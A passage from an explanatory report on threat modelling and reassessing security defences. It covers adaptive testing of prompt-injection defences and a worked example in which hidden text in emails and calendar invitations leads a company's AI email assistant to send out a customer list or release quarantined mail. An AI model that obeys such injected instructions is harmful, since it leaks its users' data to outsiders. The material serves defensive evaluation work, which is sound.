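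These attackers tried to trigger harmless actions, such as logging a blood pressure reading that the user had never mentioned. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether the model sticks to its user's request, rather than whether it recognises danger. A model might be less likely to send out a password, so the 34% may overstate the risk of serious harm.

### Planning the test

An adaptive test has more parts than a list of attacks, and a result means little unless the tester states them all. For Fabrikam's email filter, a reasonable plan might look like this:

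| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Make the assistant send the customer list to an outside address |
| Knowledge | The filter's design, settings and score for each message, but not the contents of the victim's inbox |
| Budget | 300 messages per scenario, with results also reported after 1, 10 and 100 |
| Search method | A program that rewrites its best messages after each result, with several fresh starts |
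| Human testers | Staff and outside specialists, with the same information as the program |
| Old attacks | Every message that beat an earlier version of the filter |
| Harmless tasks | 500 ordinary emails, handled with and without the filter |

The attacker's goal should be an event that a program can check, such as an email leaving the system. Nasr and colleagues found that their trained attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving anything, for instance by repeating a phrase many times. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

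It also matters whether the attacker can learn from one scenario to the next, as a real attacker would. Kurakin and colleagues ran their strongest attacker against a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with no stored strategies. The model resisted in 35% of scenarios, but in only 5% when the attacker could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios.

Human testers are expensive, but they find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues gave the same 29 scenarios to the search program and to human contestants. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because the researchers counted a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The program beat two of them, and the third succeeded in 75%.

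Models may have become more resistant since then. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this test again reused old attacks, which people had written for other models, so it doesn't measure how often skilled attackers would succeed if they could work on the new models directly.

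Testers should report the share of scenarios that at least one attacker broke, as well as the share of attempts that succeeded. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini with no defence, and 23.8% succeeded against the same version with a filter called PromptGuard. The people who attacked the two setups probably differed in skill or persistence, since the filter is very unlikely to have made the model that much easier to fool.

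The harmless emails test whether a defence also blocks ordinary work. A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, and PIGuard's relatively good result came with a large loss of ordinary work. If a defence involves retraining the model, the model also needs to be checked for changes in its other risks.

### Cost to break

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power. A developer might object that this is unfair, because Fabrikam's attackers don't have a room full of computers, 500 helpers and a copy of the filter's design, and a defence that takes a week to break can be adequate if it protects something of little value. But the researchers want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break within a day doesn't offer the kind of security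 that encryption does.

That standard is too strict for many purposes, since hardly any lock, filter or guard would meet it, but it had little effect on their results. The typical successful attack in their tests needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Shi and colleagues' attacker spent less than $10, so a student could afford either attack.

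Testers can settle much of the disagreement by reporting how many queries, or how much money or time, an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. MetaSecAlign looks nearly worthless if we compare 96% with 100%, but the rise from 14 to 37 queries is a modest benefit that could matter if Fabrikam limits how many messages a stranger can send. The published tests mostly ignore such limits. A real attacker who has to practise on the live system may get caught, unless they can practise unseen by opening their own account or downloading the same model.

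Raising the attacker's costs also helps less if the attacker can reuse the text. Suppose a text costs $10 to develop and works on 500 of 10,000 inboxes, so each success costs two cents. If a better defence raises the development cost to $1,000, each success still costs only $2, which would deter few thieves. But if the attacker has to write a new text for every victim, the same defence raises the cost of each attempt from $10 to $1,000, and most customer lists would no longer be worth stealing.

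A defence can also become easier to break while staying the same. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks of up to 150 queries in 70% of scenarios when the attacker used Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in 31% when the attacker used Argon. A developer who reports that breaking a defence takes 150 queries should therefore say which model the attacker used and when the test was run.

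## Which changes should trigger a new threat model?

A threat model, like a defence, can go out of date because attackers have improved, even if its diagram of the system is still correct. Owners therefore have to watch for outside changes as well as their own. They can't repeat the full threat model every time a programmer edits a line of code, so they also need a way to decide which events call for a new one.

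### System, attackers and evidence

The most obvious trigger is a change in the system, including any new defence. *Continuous TRAIL*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits for clients who have just received a threat model, lists four questions for deciding whether a change calls for an update. Does it add a component? Does it add a trust zone, meaning a group of components where access to one gives access to the rest? Does it add a kind of actor, such as a user role? Does it add a connection between trust zones?

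For Fabrikam's login, the answer to at least three of these questions is yes. It is a new program, it adds an authentication check (which usually means a new zone), and laptops connect to it across a trust boundary.

People without security training can answer these questions, but they can miss a change of settings because the questions are about structure. If Fabrikam extended its lockout from one night to a week, all four answers would be no, yet Eric could shut Vishal out for a week with five wrong guesses. Trail of Bits also recommends listing the assumptions that security depends on. Reviewers could then ask a fifth question, whether the change contradicts anything on that list. They would catch the longer lockout if somebody had written down that a lockout keeps a salesperson out for one evening at most.

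Attackers' abilities can also change, and defenders may not hear about it. For example, someone might publish a program that abuses a signed driver, or a patch might reveal the vulnerability it fixes. Fabrikam's own records would not show either event, so the company has to assign someone to follow security news and compare it with the threat model.

The remaining trigger is evidence that the threat model was already wrong, such as an incident, a near miss or a failed test. Reviewers should then look beyond the part that failed for other answers based on the same mistake. When Microsoft patched the 2020 version of the SharePoint attack, checking where else the dangerous object could be might have revealed the hole that was still there in 2025.

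### What a calendar catches

Triggers work only if someone notices the event and recognises that it matters. A review on a fixed date doesn't depend on that, so it can catch unreported changes and small ones that have accumulated. Suppose each small change independently has a 1% chance of making something in the threat model false. After 100 unreviewed changes, the chance that at least one has made the model wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

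Accumulated changes are easy to overlook when each review compares the system only with its previous version. IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Japan's scheme for certifying secure products, warns about this and requires developers who have made several rounds of small changes to also compare the latest version with the one evaluators originally certified.

Calendar reviews are slow, however. If an important change happens at a random time, a yearly review finds it six months later on average, whereas mass attacks on SharePoint began ten days after the July patch. Calendar reviews can also become a formality. The European Commission's guidance on its Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a law on the security of software and connected devices, says that "mechanically repeated, unchanged tests" are not enough, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers must also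 check whether new threats call for new tests, and should test riskier products more often.

### What existing rules require

Several official rules try to define which changes need a review. CM-4, from NIST's catalogue of security controls for organisations, applies even to low-risk systems. Others come from the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which independent laboratories evaluate products; PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards; and FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for the US government. The US defence rule comes from DISA, which runs the military's computer networks.

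| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the owner must do | Who judges the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST CM-4 | Any change to the system | Analyse the effects on security and privacy before making it | The organisation's own staff |
| Common Criteria | A change to a certified product | Minor change: report on its impact. Major change: pay for a new independent evaluation | The developer makes the case and the evaluation authority decides |
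| PCI DSS | A "significant change", and at least once a year | Carry out penetration tests | The business |
| FedRAMP | A "significant change" | Notify government customers before or after it, depending on its type | The cloud provider |
| US defence rule | Each release, a change in design or function, or a new threat | Review the threat model and update it | The developer, with approval from security officers |
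| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A "substantial modification" | Show again that the product complies | The manufacturer, who tells any outside assessor |

Of the six rules, only the US defence rule mentions threat models. Under the September 2025 version, DISA's *Threat models must be documented and reviewed for each application release* (2025), inspectors check that a threat model exists, that it covers threats and countermeasures, and that the parts it lists match the real application. Inspectors making these checks would catch a threat model written before the login existed, but they would learn little about whether anyone had thought hard about the login.

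FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* uses NIST's definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". This is somewhat circular, because people can't tell whether a change is likely to affect security until they have analysed it. CM-4, a control in the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, avoids the problem by setting no threshold and requiring an analysis of changes "prior to change implementation", as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-4 Impact Analyses*. According to Open Security Architecture, that analysis includes deciding whether the change calls for additional controls. The sensible way to combine the two is to look quickly at every change, then properly review the few that seem to need it.

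The CRA comes close to this. Under the Commission's guidance of July 2026, a software update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance with the law. The manufacturer must then reassess the product as if it were new, but need not repeat tests on unaffected parts. Even when an update is not substantial, the manufacturer must keep its risk assessment up to date, Orrick reports. The guidance isn't binding, and most of the law's duties begin only in December 2027.

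Reusing old results saves a lot of work, but someone first has to identify the parts the change didn't affect. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which describes the March 2026 draft guidance, says assessors should focus on the modified parts while still considering their effect on the whole product.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on security. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), which sets out the Common Criteria rules, says that a change to a tiny part of a product may have far-reaching effects, while a widespread change may have none. It also says that there is "no fixed method" for telling minor changes from major ones, that several minor changes can add up to a major one, and that a bug fix may be minor or major. The CCDB document has a newer edition from February 2024, according to *Assurance Continuity* (2025) by CSEC, Sweden's certification body.

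These rules also distinguish changes to the product from changes in attackers' abilities. When a developer gets a certificate extended to a slightly changed product, the extension gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate was issued. That assurance requires a "re-assessment", in which the laboratory tests the unchanged product against current attacks. A buyer could easily assume that a recent extension included this testing.

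### Who decides that a change is minor?

The people who judge a change often have a reason to call it minor. Suppose a review costs $20,000, and a change has a 2% chance of creating a vulnerability that would cause $5 million of damage. If the review would find the vulnerability, it saves $100,000 on average and is worth doing. But if customers would bear 90% of the damage, the review saves the company only $10,000 on average, so the company is better off skipping it. Engineers with a release deadline may bear none of the damage, which gives them even less reason to ask for a review.

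The law can strengthen this incentive. According to Linklaters, products that were on the EU market before 11 December 2027 come under the CRA only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The maker of an older product can therefore avoid new duties by deciding that an update is not substantial.

FedRAMP used to require cloud providers to ask permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls this requirement one of the largest incentives for providers to build separate government versions of their services. Presumably, providers didn't want a government customer to hold up improvements for everyone else. A strict rule can therefore delay new defences as well as other changes. Since February 2026, providers have been able to notify customers instead, and all providers must adopt the new process in 2027.

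Under the new process in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider sorts its own changes into three types. A transformative change, such as moving the whole service to a different kind of infrastructure, requires 30 business days' notice. For an adaptive change, such as replacing one scanning tool with a similar one, the provider tells customers within ten business days after finishing. Routine recurring changes require no notice.

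Routine changes include updates to firewall rules and to the patterns that security software looks for. CrowdStrike's faulty file of July 2024 was a pattern update. Such updates still count as routine because there are too many to hold a meeting about each one. A review would have been more useful that February, when CrowdStrike introduced the new type of pattern and could have asked what the worst possible file could do to a customer's computer. If there are good limits on what a file can do, individual files can go out without a new threat model.

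FedRAMP limits providers' freedom mainly through records. Providers must document how they classified each change, show those records to FedRAMP on request, and name the person who approved any change that requires notice. If a provider is under a formal plan to correct earlier failures, FedRAMP can require it to ask permission again. There is no evidence yet on how often providers misclassify changes under the new process. Customers will find it hard to spot misclassified changes because they are never told about changes the provider has called routine.

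Under the Common Criteria, the developer reports on the effects of a change, and the authority that oversaw the original evaluation decides whether the change is minor. The developer can't take the report to a different authority. However, the original authority relies on the developer's own account of the change, and the rules assume that it trusts the developer to an appropriate degree.

The Japanese rules for re-assessment limit selective reporting by making applicants decide whether to publish the report before they know the result. An applicant who chooses to keep the report private can't switch to publication later. A good result extends the certificate only if the applicant chose publication, and a bad result in a private report ends the certificate. However, a developer who expects a bad result can choose not to apply.

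A company without an outside authority can have someone other than a change's owner classify the change, and can later review a random sample of the changes labelled minor. If 10% of those labels are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one mistake. The review also gives engineers a reason to label the next change more carefully.

### Microsoft's models of single features

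A team can follow a trigger exactly and still produce the wrong kind of threat model. In the mid-2000s, Microsoft's development rules required a threat model for "all new features". An engineer there confirms in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling, part 1* that this meant every feature in every product. Each feature belonged to a small team, so it seemed natural for that team to write the threat model too. Microsoft's *The Trouble with Threat Modeling* (2007) says that when feature teams are involved, instead of the work being left to central experts, "everyone thinks about security early".

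Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, recalls that these small models multiplied rapidly. They were very hard to combine into a model of a whole product because nobody had derived them from a shared view of it. The product security teams could have created that view, but they usually had more pressing work.

Suppose one Fabrikam team adds the login and another puts the weekly reports on a web page. The login team models the program that collects files and leaves the reports to the other team. The report team assumes that only people who have logged in can reach the page. Each model may describe its own feature well, but neither team has checked whether the login covers the report page. With 30 features there are 435 pairs that might interact this way, and a rule that applies to one feature at a time makes nobody responsible for checking them.

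This is an experienced practitioner's recollection rather than a measurement, and the small models may have had other faults. Shostack's later retrospective, *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling*, says the process worked well with certain experts in the room and sometimes went wrong without them. The first step of the process was to list every assumption, which he calls impossible, and nobody ever went back to the list.

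So a trigger should normally lead the team to revise one shared model by adding the new feature or defence to it. Drawing that model for the first time can take a lot of work. Shostack mentions a large online service where four people spent several months diagramming the data flows, although a small start-up might finish its whole threat model in a few hours to a week. Many of Microsoft's large product teams later made such diagrams and found them worthwhile.

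Frequent releases make this harder. Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues note in *Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects* (2018) that threat modelling had not spread widely among teams that develop software in short cycles. The US defence rule would require about 250 reviews a year from a team that releases every working day. Most of them would have to be quick checks that the shared model is still right.

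### Reassessing AI safeguards

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recommends five steps. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work (partly through outsiders), and plans how to reassess them regularly. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. By this standard, even excellent test results are not enough without a plan to repeat the tests.

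AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. In it, testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get around the safeguards. A mathematical model then uses this to estimate how much real misuse the safeguards would discourage. After release, the developer keeps evaluating the safeguards, for instance by paying outsiders who report jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes how it offers the AI model.

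Suppose the argument holds only while a skilled person needs at least 40 hours to find a jailbreak, and the typical time for outsiders drops to 15 hours. The developer must then act, whether the cause is a new attack method or an update wrongly classed as minor. Setting the threshold in advance leaves less room for wishful thinking than discussing what to do after the bad news. But the developer chooses the threshold, and the measurements don't include jailbreaks that people find and keep to themselves. AISI's example also concerns an imaginary company, so it doesn't show how a real one would behave when the number fell.

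Real developers' promises are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

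Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Some weakened their promises in later versions without a change log to show outsiders why. Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than conduct, so a company may do more or less than it promises. Their scores cover risk management in general, not reassessment alone, and date from 2025, so they don't reflect later revisions.

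The policies now have some legal weight. Companies whose general-purpose models pose the most serious risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets set criteria. In California, a large developer that violates its own policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Legal consequences make the promises more credible, but they also encourage companies to write promises that are hard to break. Promising to reassess a safeguard "as appropriate" is much safer for a company than promising to do so within 30 days of every new model.

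### When the fix can't wait

During an attack, a defender may have to install a defence first and examine it later. FedRAMP allows this even for transformative changes. The provider must still follow its emergency procedures, notify everyone concerned, supply the usual documents afterwards, and complete an appropriate assessment once the incident is over. The rule sets no deadline for that assessment, although it specifies timing in days for ordinary changes.

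An emergency fix needs a review deadline because the pressure to review it disappears once it seems to work. Many users probably left the AWS hot patch running long after they needed it. Whoever approves an emergency fix can name a reviewer and a review date, and have the fix switch itself off on that date unless someone renews it. The original hole could reopen if the fix expires unnoticed, so the reviewer needs a warning beforehand.

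Even in an emergency, engineers have time to ask what privileges a fix will have, what untrusted material it will handle, and how to undo it. For the AWS hot patch, the first two answers would have been root access to the host and any program named "java" in a customer's container. An engineer could have written those down in a minute. AWS might still have released the patch that day, but it would have known what to fix next.

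## How is the threat model re-run, step by step?

Once a change has triggered a review, somebody has to work out which of the old answers still hold. Published guides contain less advice on this than on writing a first threat model. The last of the six steps in W3C's process is simply "Iterate", which means inviting comments and updating the model. Trail of Bits gives more detailed instructions for adding a component to an existing model, but treats a defence like any other component. A re-run that also covers the particular problems of defences takes nine steps:

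1. Redraw the system with the defence as part of it.
2. List the defence's inputs, privileges, secrets and dependencies.
3. Apply STRIDE to the defence and its connections.
4. List second-order threats, meaning attacks on the defence or around it.
5. Ask the eight probe questions of Chua and colleagues.
6. Recheck the assumptions behind the earlier answers.
7. Repeat the old tests and add new ones.
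8. Compare all the measured risks before and after the change.
9. Record the residual risk, an owner, a plan for undoing the defence and the next trigger.

### Round one: a detector that quarantines mail

Fabrikam's AI assistant reads and answers the salespeople's email and also reads their calendar invitations. Suppose testers who know the system try to use prompt injection to make it send the customer list to a stranger, and succeed in 60 of 100 scenarios by email and in 50 by calendar invitation. All figures for the assistant are illustrative.

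The original threat model accepts the calendar risk because email works better for the attacker. It also accepts the risk that an attacker could stop a salesperson from receiving mail, because doing so would require flooding the mail server.

Fabrikam now installs a detector that checks all incoming email for prompt injection. The detector moves suspicious messages to a quarantine, which two IT employees review each morning.

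Threat models mostly treat a defence as present or absent, according to Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, so they miss flaws in its design. Their example is an audit log, which becomes less effective if nobody cleans the data that goes into it. According to *Security Threat Modeling*, by Sion, Yskout and colleagues, the usual diagrams have only five types of element. None of the five represents a defence, so Fabrikam draws the detector as a process and the quarantine as a data store. Four data flows connect them to the mail server, the inboxes and the computer department.

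The method used earlier for the login gives 6 + 3 + (4 × 3) = 21 combinations of part and threat to check here. Shostack's rule of thumb is about five threats per diagram element, or 30 for these six elements. The exact number doesn't matter much, but a team that has found only three threats should probably keep looking.

The detector's inputs are emails and attachments from strangers. It has the privilege of hiding any email from its recipient. Its secrets include the score at which it quarantines a message and the confidential customer mail that the quarantine will contain. It depends on an outside supplier's AI model and on the two employees.

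Applying STRIDE then reveals several threats. An attacker could exploit a bug in the program that opens attachments, take over the detector and read everyone's mail. The two employees could read private offers in the quarantine. Eric, who is still competing with Vishal, could get Vishal's mail blocked by sending him and a customer a friendly email with instructions for the assistant at the bottom, in white text on a white background. The customer's replies would quote the hidden text, so the detector would quarantine them.

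The easiest way around the detector is a calendar invitation, because the assistant reads invitations but the detector doesn't. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, a 2026 study of an AI healthcare assistant, describes a more systematic way to find such routes. It treats every data flow across a security boundary as a possible attack route, and then uses attack–defence trees. Each tree starts with an attacker's goal and branches into the ways to reach it, the defences against each, and the attacks on those defences.

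Chua and colleagues also meant their probe questions to help people plan evaluations, so it makes sense to write down how to check each answer.

| Probe question, shortened | Answer for the detector | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| How might it displace harm to others? | Attackers may turn to customers who have no detector | Ask customers about new attacks |
| What insecure norms might it create? | Salespeople may assume that any email they receive is safe | Send harmless test frauds before and after |
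| Whom does it burden? | Two employees have to check the quarantine | Record the hours |
| How could someone use it in an attack? | Eric can block Vishal's mail | Have testers try it |
| How does wrong classification cause harm? | An order may arrive after the quarter ends | Count genuine emails in quarantine and measure the delay |
| How could it amplify harm? | No plausible answer | None |
| How might it disrupt another defence? | Salespeople no longer see suspicious emails, so they stop reporting them | Compare the number of reports |
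| Which groups are more at risk? | Customers writing in languages that the detector handles badly | Compare error rates by language |

Fabrikam leaves the amplification answer blank. An invented answer would make the table look more thorough, but someone would have to spend time checking it.

Next, the team rereads the reasons for its earlier decisions. Email is no longer clearly the easier route, and Eric doesn't have to flood a server to stop Vishal's mail, so the team reopens both of the risks it had accepted.

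| Threat | Before round one | After the re-run | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant send out the customer list | Open | Reduced | The detector stops most such emails |
| A calendar invitation does the same | Accepted | Reopened | Email is no longer the easier route |
| Someone keeps a salesperson from receiving mail | Accepted | Reopened | A line of hidden text is now enough |
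| Someone alters mail on its way to Fabrikam | Closed | Closed | Encryption still protects the connection |
| An attacker takes over the detector and reads everyone's mail | Not listed | New | The detector opens attachments from strangers |

The testers repeat their old attacks and adapt new ones to the detector. Email attacks now succeed in 15 of 100 scenarios instead of 60, but calendar attacks still succeed in 50, so the success rate of the attacker's best route has fallen by only ten percentage points. The testers also use Eric's trick to block 70 of 100 conversations. The detector quarantines 40 of the 20,000 genuine emails that arrive each day.

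Fabrikam puts one person in charge of the detector and writes down how to remove it. Switching it off isn't enough, because the quarantine will still hold mail. If somebody moved all of it back to the inboxes, the assistant would read every attack the detector had caught.

### Round two: more channels and a release button

Fabrikam extends the detector to calendar invitations and makes it open attachments in an isolated program. It also gives salespeople a list of their own quarantined emails, with a button to release them. Vishal can now retrieve a customer's order in a few minutes instead of waiting until the next morning. Only the computer department can release invitations.

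In the new diagram, the release button adds a data flow from the quarantine to the inbox, where the assistant reads the mail. Trail of Bits recommends asking whether each new connection crosses a trust boundary, what controls protect it, and whether it gives anyone new privileges or breaks an old assumption. This one crosses a trust boundary because it moves text that Fabrikam distrusts to a program that can send mail. Two specialists used to decide which messages to release, but that decision now belongs to 200 salespeople who are hoping to find orders.

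The testers therefore write emails that look like urgent orders and don't try to get past the detector. Salespeople release 40 out of 100, and the assistant follows the hidden instructions in 24 of those. In round one, the best email attack worked in 15 scenarios, so the button has made email attacks more successful.

In the re-run, Fabrikam also finds that the assistant works through the salesperson's account and can press the release button itself. An email that gets past the detector could contain instructions for the assistant to release another email. Fabrikam immediately blocks this route by requiring a code from the salesperson's phone for each release.

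| Threat | Before round two | After the re-run | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant send out the customer list | Reduced | Reopened | A salesperson can release the email to the assistant |
| A calendar invitation does the same | Reopened | Reduced | The detector now checks invitations |
| Someone keeps a salesperson from receiving mail | Reopened | Reduced | The salesperson can release the mail |
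| Someone alters mail on its way to Fabrikam | Closed | Closed | No change |
| An attacker takes over the detector and reads everyone's mail | New | Reduced | Attachments open in an isolated program |
| The assistant releases mail itself | Not listed | New, then closed | Each release needs a code from a phone |

If the table had a single row for "prompt injection", the large improvement against calendar attacks would have hidden the smaller setback against email attacks.

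Fabrikam could stop the assistant from reading released mail, but the salespeople want its help with those orders. That change also wouldn't stop the attacks the detector misses, which now succeed in 15 scenarios by email and 18 by calendar.

### Round three: confirmation for new addresses

As its third defence, Fabrikam makes the assistant ask the salesperson to confirm before it sends mail to a new address. The assistant must ask no matter how the malicious text reached it.

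The team adds a confirmation window and a list of known addresses to the diagram, and finds an attack on each. If the assistant writes the text in the window, hidden instructions could make it describe a stranger as an old customer. Fabrikam therefore has ordinary code display the real address and the names of any attached files. An attacker could also get onto the list by sending a harmless enquiry and waiting for a reply. To slow this down, Fabrikam treats every address as new for 30 days, which raises the number of confirmations from 400 to 1,000 a day.

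In the tests, salespeople approve about a quarter of the malicious requests. Each of the three types of attack now succeeds in four to six scenarios.

| Illustrative measure | No defence | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks by email that passes the detector, out of 100 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Successful attacks by calendar invitation, out of 100 | 50 | 50 | 18 | 5 |
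| Successful attacks by email that a salesperson releases, out of 100 | – | – | 24 | 6 |
| Conversations that Eric can block for over an hour, out of 100 | 0 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Genuine emails and invitations in quarantine per day | 0 | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| Confirmation requests per day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The possible damage is smaller too. Without a salesperson's approval, an attacker can still make the assistant send a customer the wrong price, but can't make it send the customer list to a new address.

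The confirmations interrupt each salesperson five times a day. At ten seconds each, the 1,000 daily confirmations take nearly three hours of staff time. Almost all the requests are harmless, so salespeople may start approving them without reading them. If they approved 60% of malicious requests instead of a quarter, the attack on released mail would succeed in about 14 scenarios instead of six. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which discusses similar prompts in AI programming tools, recommends evaluating whether users can make informed decisions without getting used to approving everything. A test in the first week can't detect that habit, so Fabrikam needs to repeat the test after a month or two.

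| Threat | Before round three | After the re-run | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant send out the customer list | Reopened | Reduced | A salesperson must approve new addresses |
| A calendar invitation does the same | Reduced | Reduced further | The same check applies |
| Someone keeps a salesperson from receiving mail | Reduced | Accepted | Few conversations stay blocked for long |
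| Someone alters mail on its way to Fabrikam | Closed | Closed | No change |
| An attacker takes over the detector and reads everyone's mail | Reduced | Accepted | No change to the detector |
| The assistant releases mail itself | Closed | Closed | No change |
| An attacker waits 30 days to become a known contact | Not listed | New, accepted | Few attackers would wait that long |
| Salespeople approve requests out of habit | Not listed | New | Fabrikam will test this again |

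The record for round three might show that attacks still succeed in up to 6% of scenarios by any one route, and that the head of sales accepts this and becomes the owner. One setting turns the confirmations off, but that reopens the first row of the table, so the plan for undoing them should require the assistant to stop sending mail to new addresses while they are off. The next review starts when testers get more than 40% of malicious requests approved, when the assistant gains access to another source of text, or when the supplier changes the AI model. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* explains that a model update can change an AI agent's behaviour and make a previously safe way of working unsafe.

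### How much to redo

Fabrikam's table has only eight rows, but a real one can be much longer. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a company's system that uses AI to process customers' emails and write market reports. The system's diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. With five threats for each of these 46 elements, the full table would have about 230 rows. Rechecking every row after each new defence would take so long that the team would probably stop doing it.

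GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, uses a seven-stage method. According to *Threat Modeling*, a page in its staff handbook, only stages four to six are necessary in many cases. These cover threats, weaknesses and attacks, and include comparing the attack surface before and after the change. Skipping the first three stages is riskier after adding a defence, because the third diagrams data flows and trust boundaries, which the defence may have changed. The team should at least redraw the part of the diagram around the defence.

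A reasonable rule is to recheck any row that involves something connected to the defence, or whose status depends on an assumption that has changed. The team can add a few randomly chosen rows in case the rule misses something. This works only if the team has recorded the reason for each row's status. If the calendar row had been marked only "accepted", nobody would have known that the decision depended on email being easier. Trail of Bits advises clients to record why they chose a particular fix or accepted a risk.

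W3C warns that people struggle to absorb huge tables of threats, and recommends a short list with the most important ones first. That is good advice for a document meant for other readers, but the team also needs the full list. Someone shortening the list would consider cutting accepted risks first, and both rows that reopened in round one were accepted risks.

Shostack estimates that a group with an experienced threat modeller can draw a component and find threats to it in about an hour. By that estimate, a round that adds two components needs two hours of meetings, or eight person-hours for a group of four. The tests will probably take longer, especially if they involve salespeople who mustn't know which emails are fake.

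The threat lists a team uses can matter more than how many rows it rechecks. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three threat-modelling methods designed for AI on one company's system and compared the results with a standard list of ten risks. All three methods missed five of the nine risks that applied to the system, including "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power to act than is safe. Fabrikam's third round deals with this risk, and a team that relied on any of the three methods might never have reached that round. However, the study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which risks.

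Seven of the company's developers also gave their opinions on the methods. They wanted templates, a short training session, clear ownership, and a connection to the system they already use to track work. They had read a report about the methods but had not used them, so their answers show what might get a team to start re-running a threat model, but not whether the team would keep going.

### AI tools that draft threat models

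An AI tool can produce a list of threats in minutes, which is attractive to a team that has to repeat the work. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool at JPMorgan Chase. The tool turns an architecture diagram into a written description of the system, then lists threats with their STRIDE categories. Eight of the bank's experts each checked the output for a system they had already modelled by hand. They marked 85 of the 246 threats (35%) as false positives.

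The experts mostly agreed that the tool improved their work. The researchers say it takes minutes instead of weeks or months, but that doesn't include the time needed to check the output. At three minutes per threat, checking the output for an average system takes about an hour and a half, so the tool still saves a lot of time. A more serious gap is that the study didn't measure how many threats the tool missed. The researchers could have compared its output with the experts' own threat models, but they decided that those models differed too much in format and approach to serve as a standard.

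Studies that do compare AI output with human work are less encouraging. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, evaluated 56 threat models from six tools. The tools found threats somewhat similar to those people had listed, but performed poorly overall, especially on threats that take expert knowledge to find. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports a similar result for three AI models on 24 system descriptions. The models sped up the work and found some plausible threats that weren't on the researchers' list of 745, but lacked an expert's depth and reliability.

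Sorting threats into the STRIDE categories is easier, but models still make mistakes. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports a best accuracy of 72% in a test on 5G mobile networks. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) found that larger models usually did better, but not by enough to make them reliable.

The best result comes from Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, on two applications deliberately built with vulnerabilities for security training. Using GPT-5, ThreMoLIA listed threats that matched 65 of the 70 known vulnerabilities, while Microsoft's older tool, which derives threats from a diagram by fixed rules, matched 39. ThreMoLIA found all ten vulnerabilities in an AI customer-support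 feature, none of which Microsoft's tool found.

However, the researchers counted how many vulnerabilities each tool found but not how many useless threats it listed, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100%. GPT-5 may also have seen descriptions of the two applications in its training data, although the researchers changed the applications' names to reduce this risk. On the larger application, ThreMoLIA covered 54 of 63 vulnerabilities in one configuration, 52 in another, and 58 when the researchers combined the results. Running such a tool more than once is therefore worthwhile, though it gives people more to check.

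All these tests involved producing a first threat model, so they don't show whether a tool can recognise that a new detector has made an old assumption false. Fabrikam could test this by giving a tool the original threat table and the round-one diagram, and checking whether it reopens the calendar row. The strongest models have improved since these tests, so the poor results from 2025 may be out of date.

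Some commercial tools update a threat model as the software changes. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a tool of the same name that drafts a threat model from a project's code and then uses it to look for vulnerabilities in each change. Users can edit the threat model, and when they change a finding's severity rating, the tool can use that to refine the model. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than half during early testing, but doesn't give the rate before or after. The tool starts from the code, so it is unlikely to detect that salespeople have stopped reading confirmation requests.

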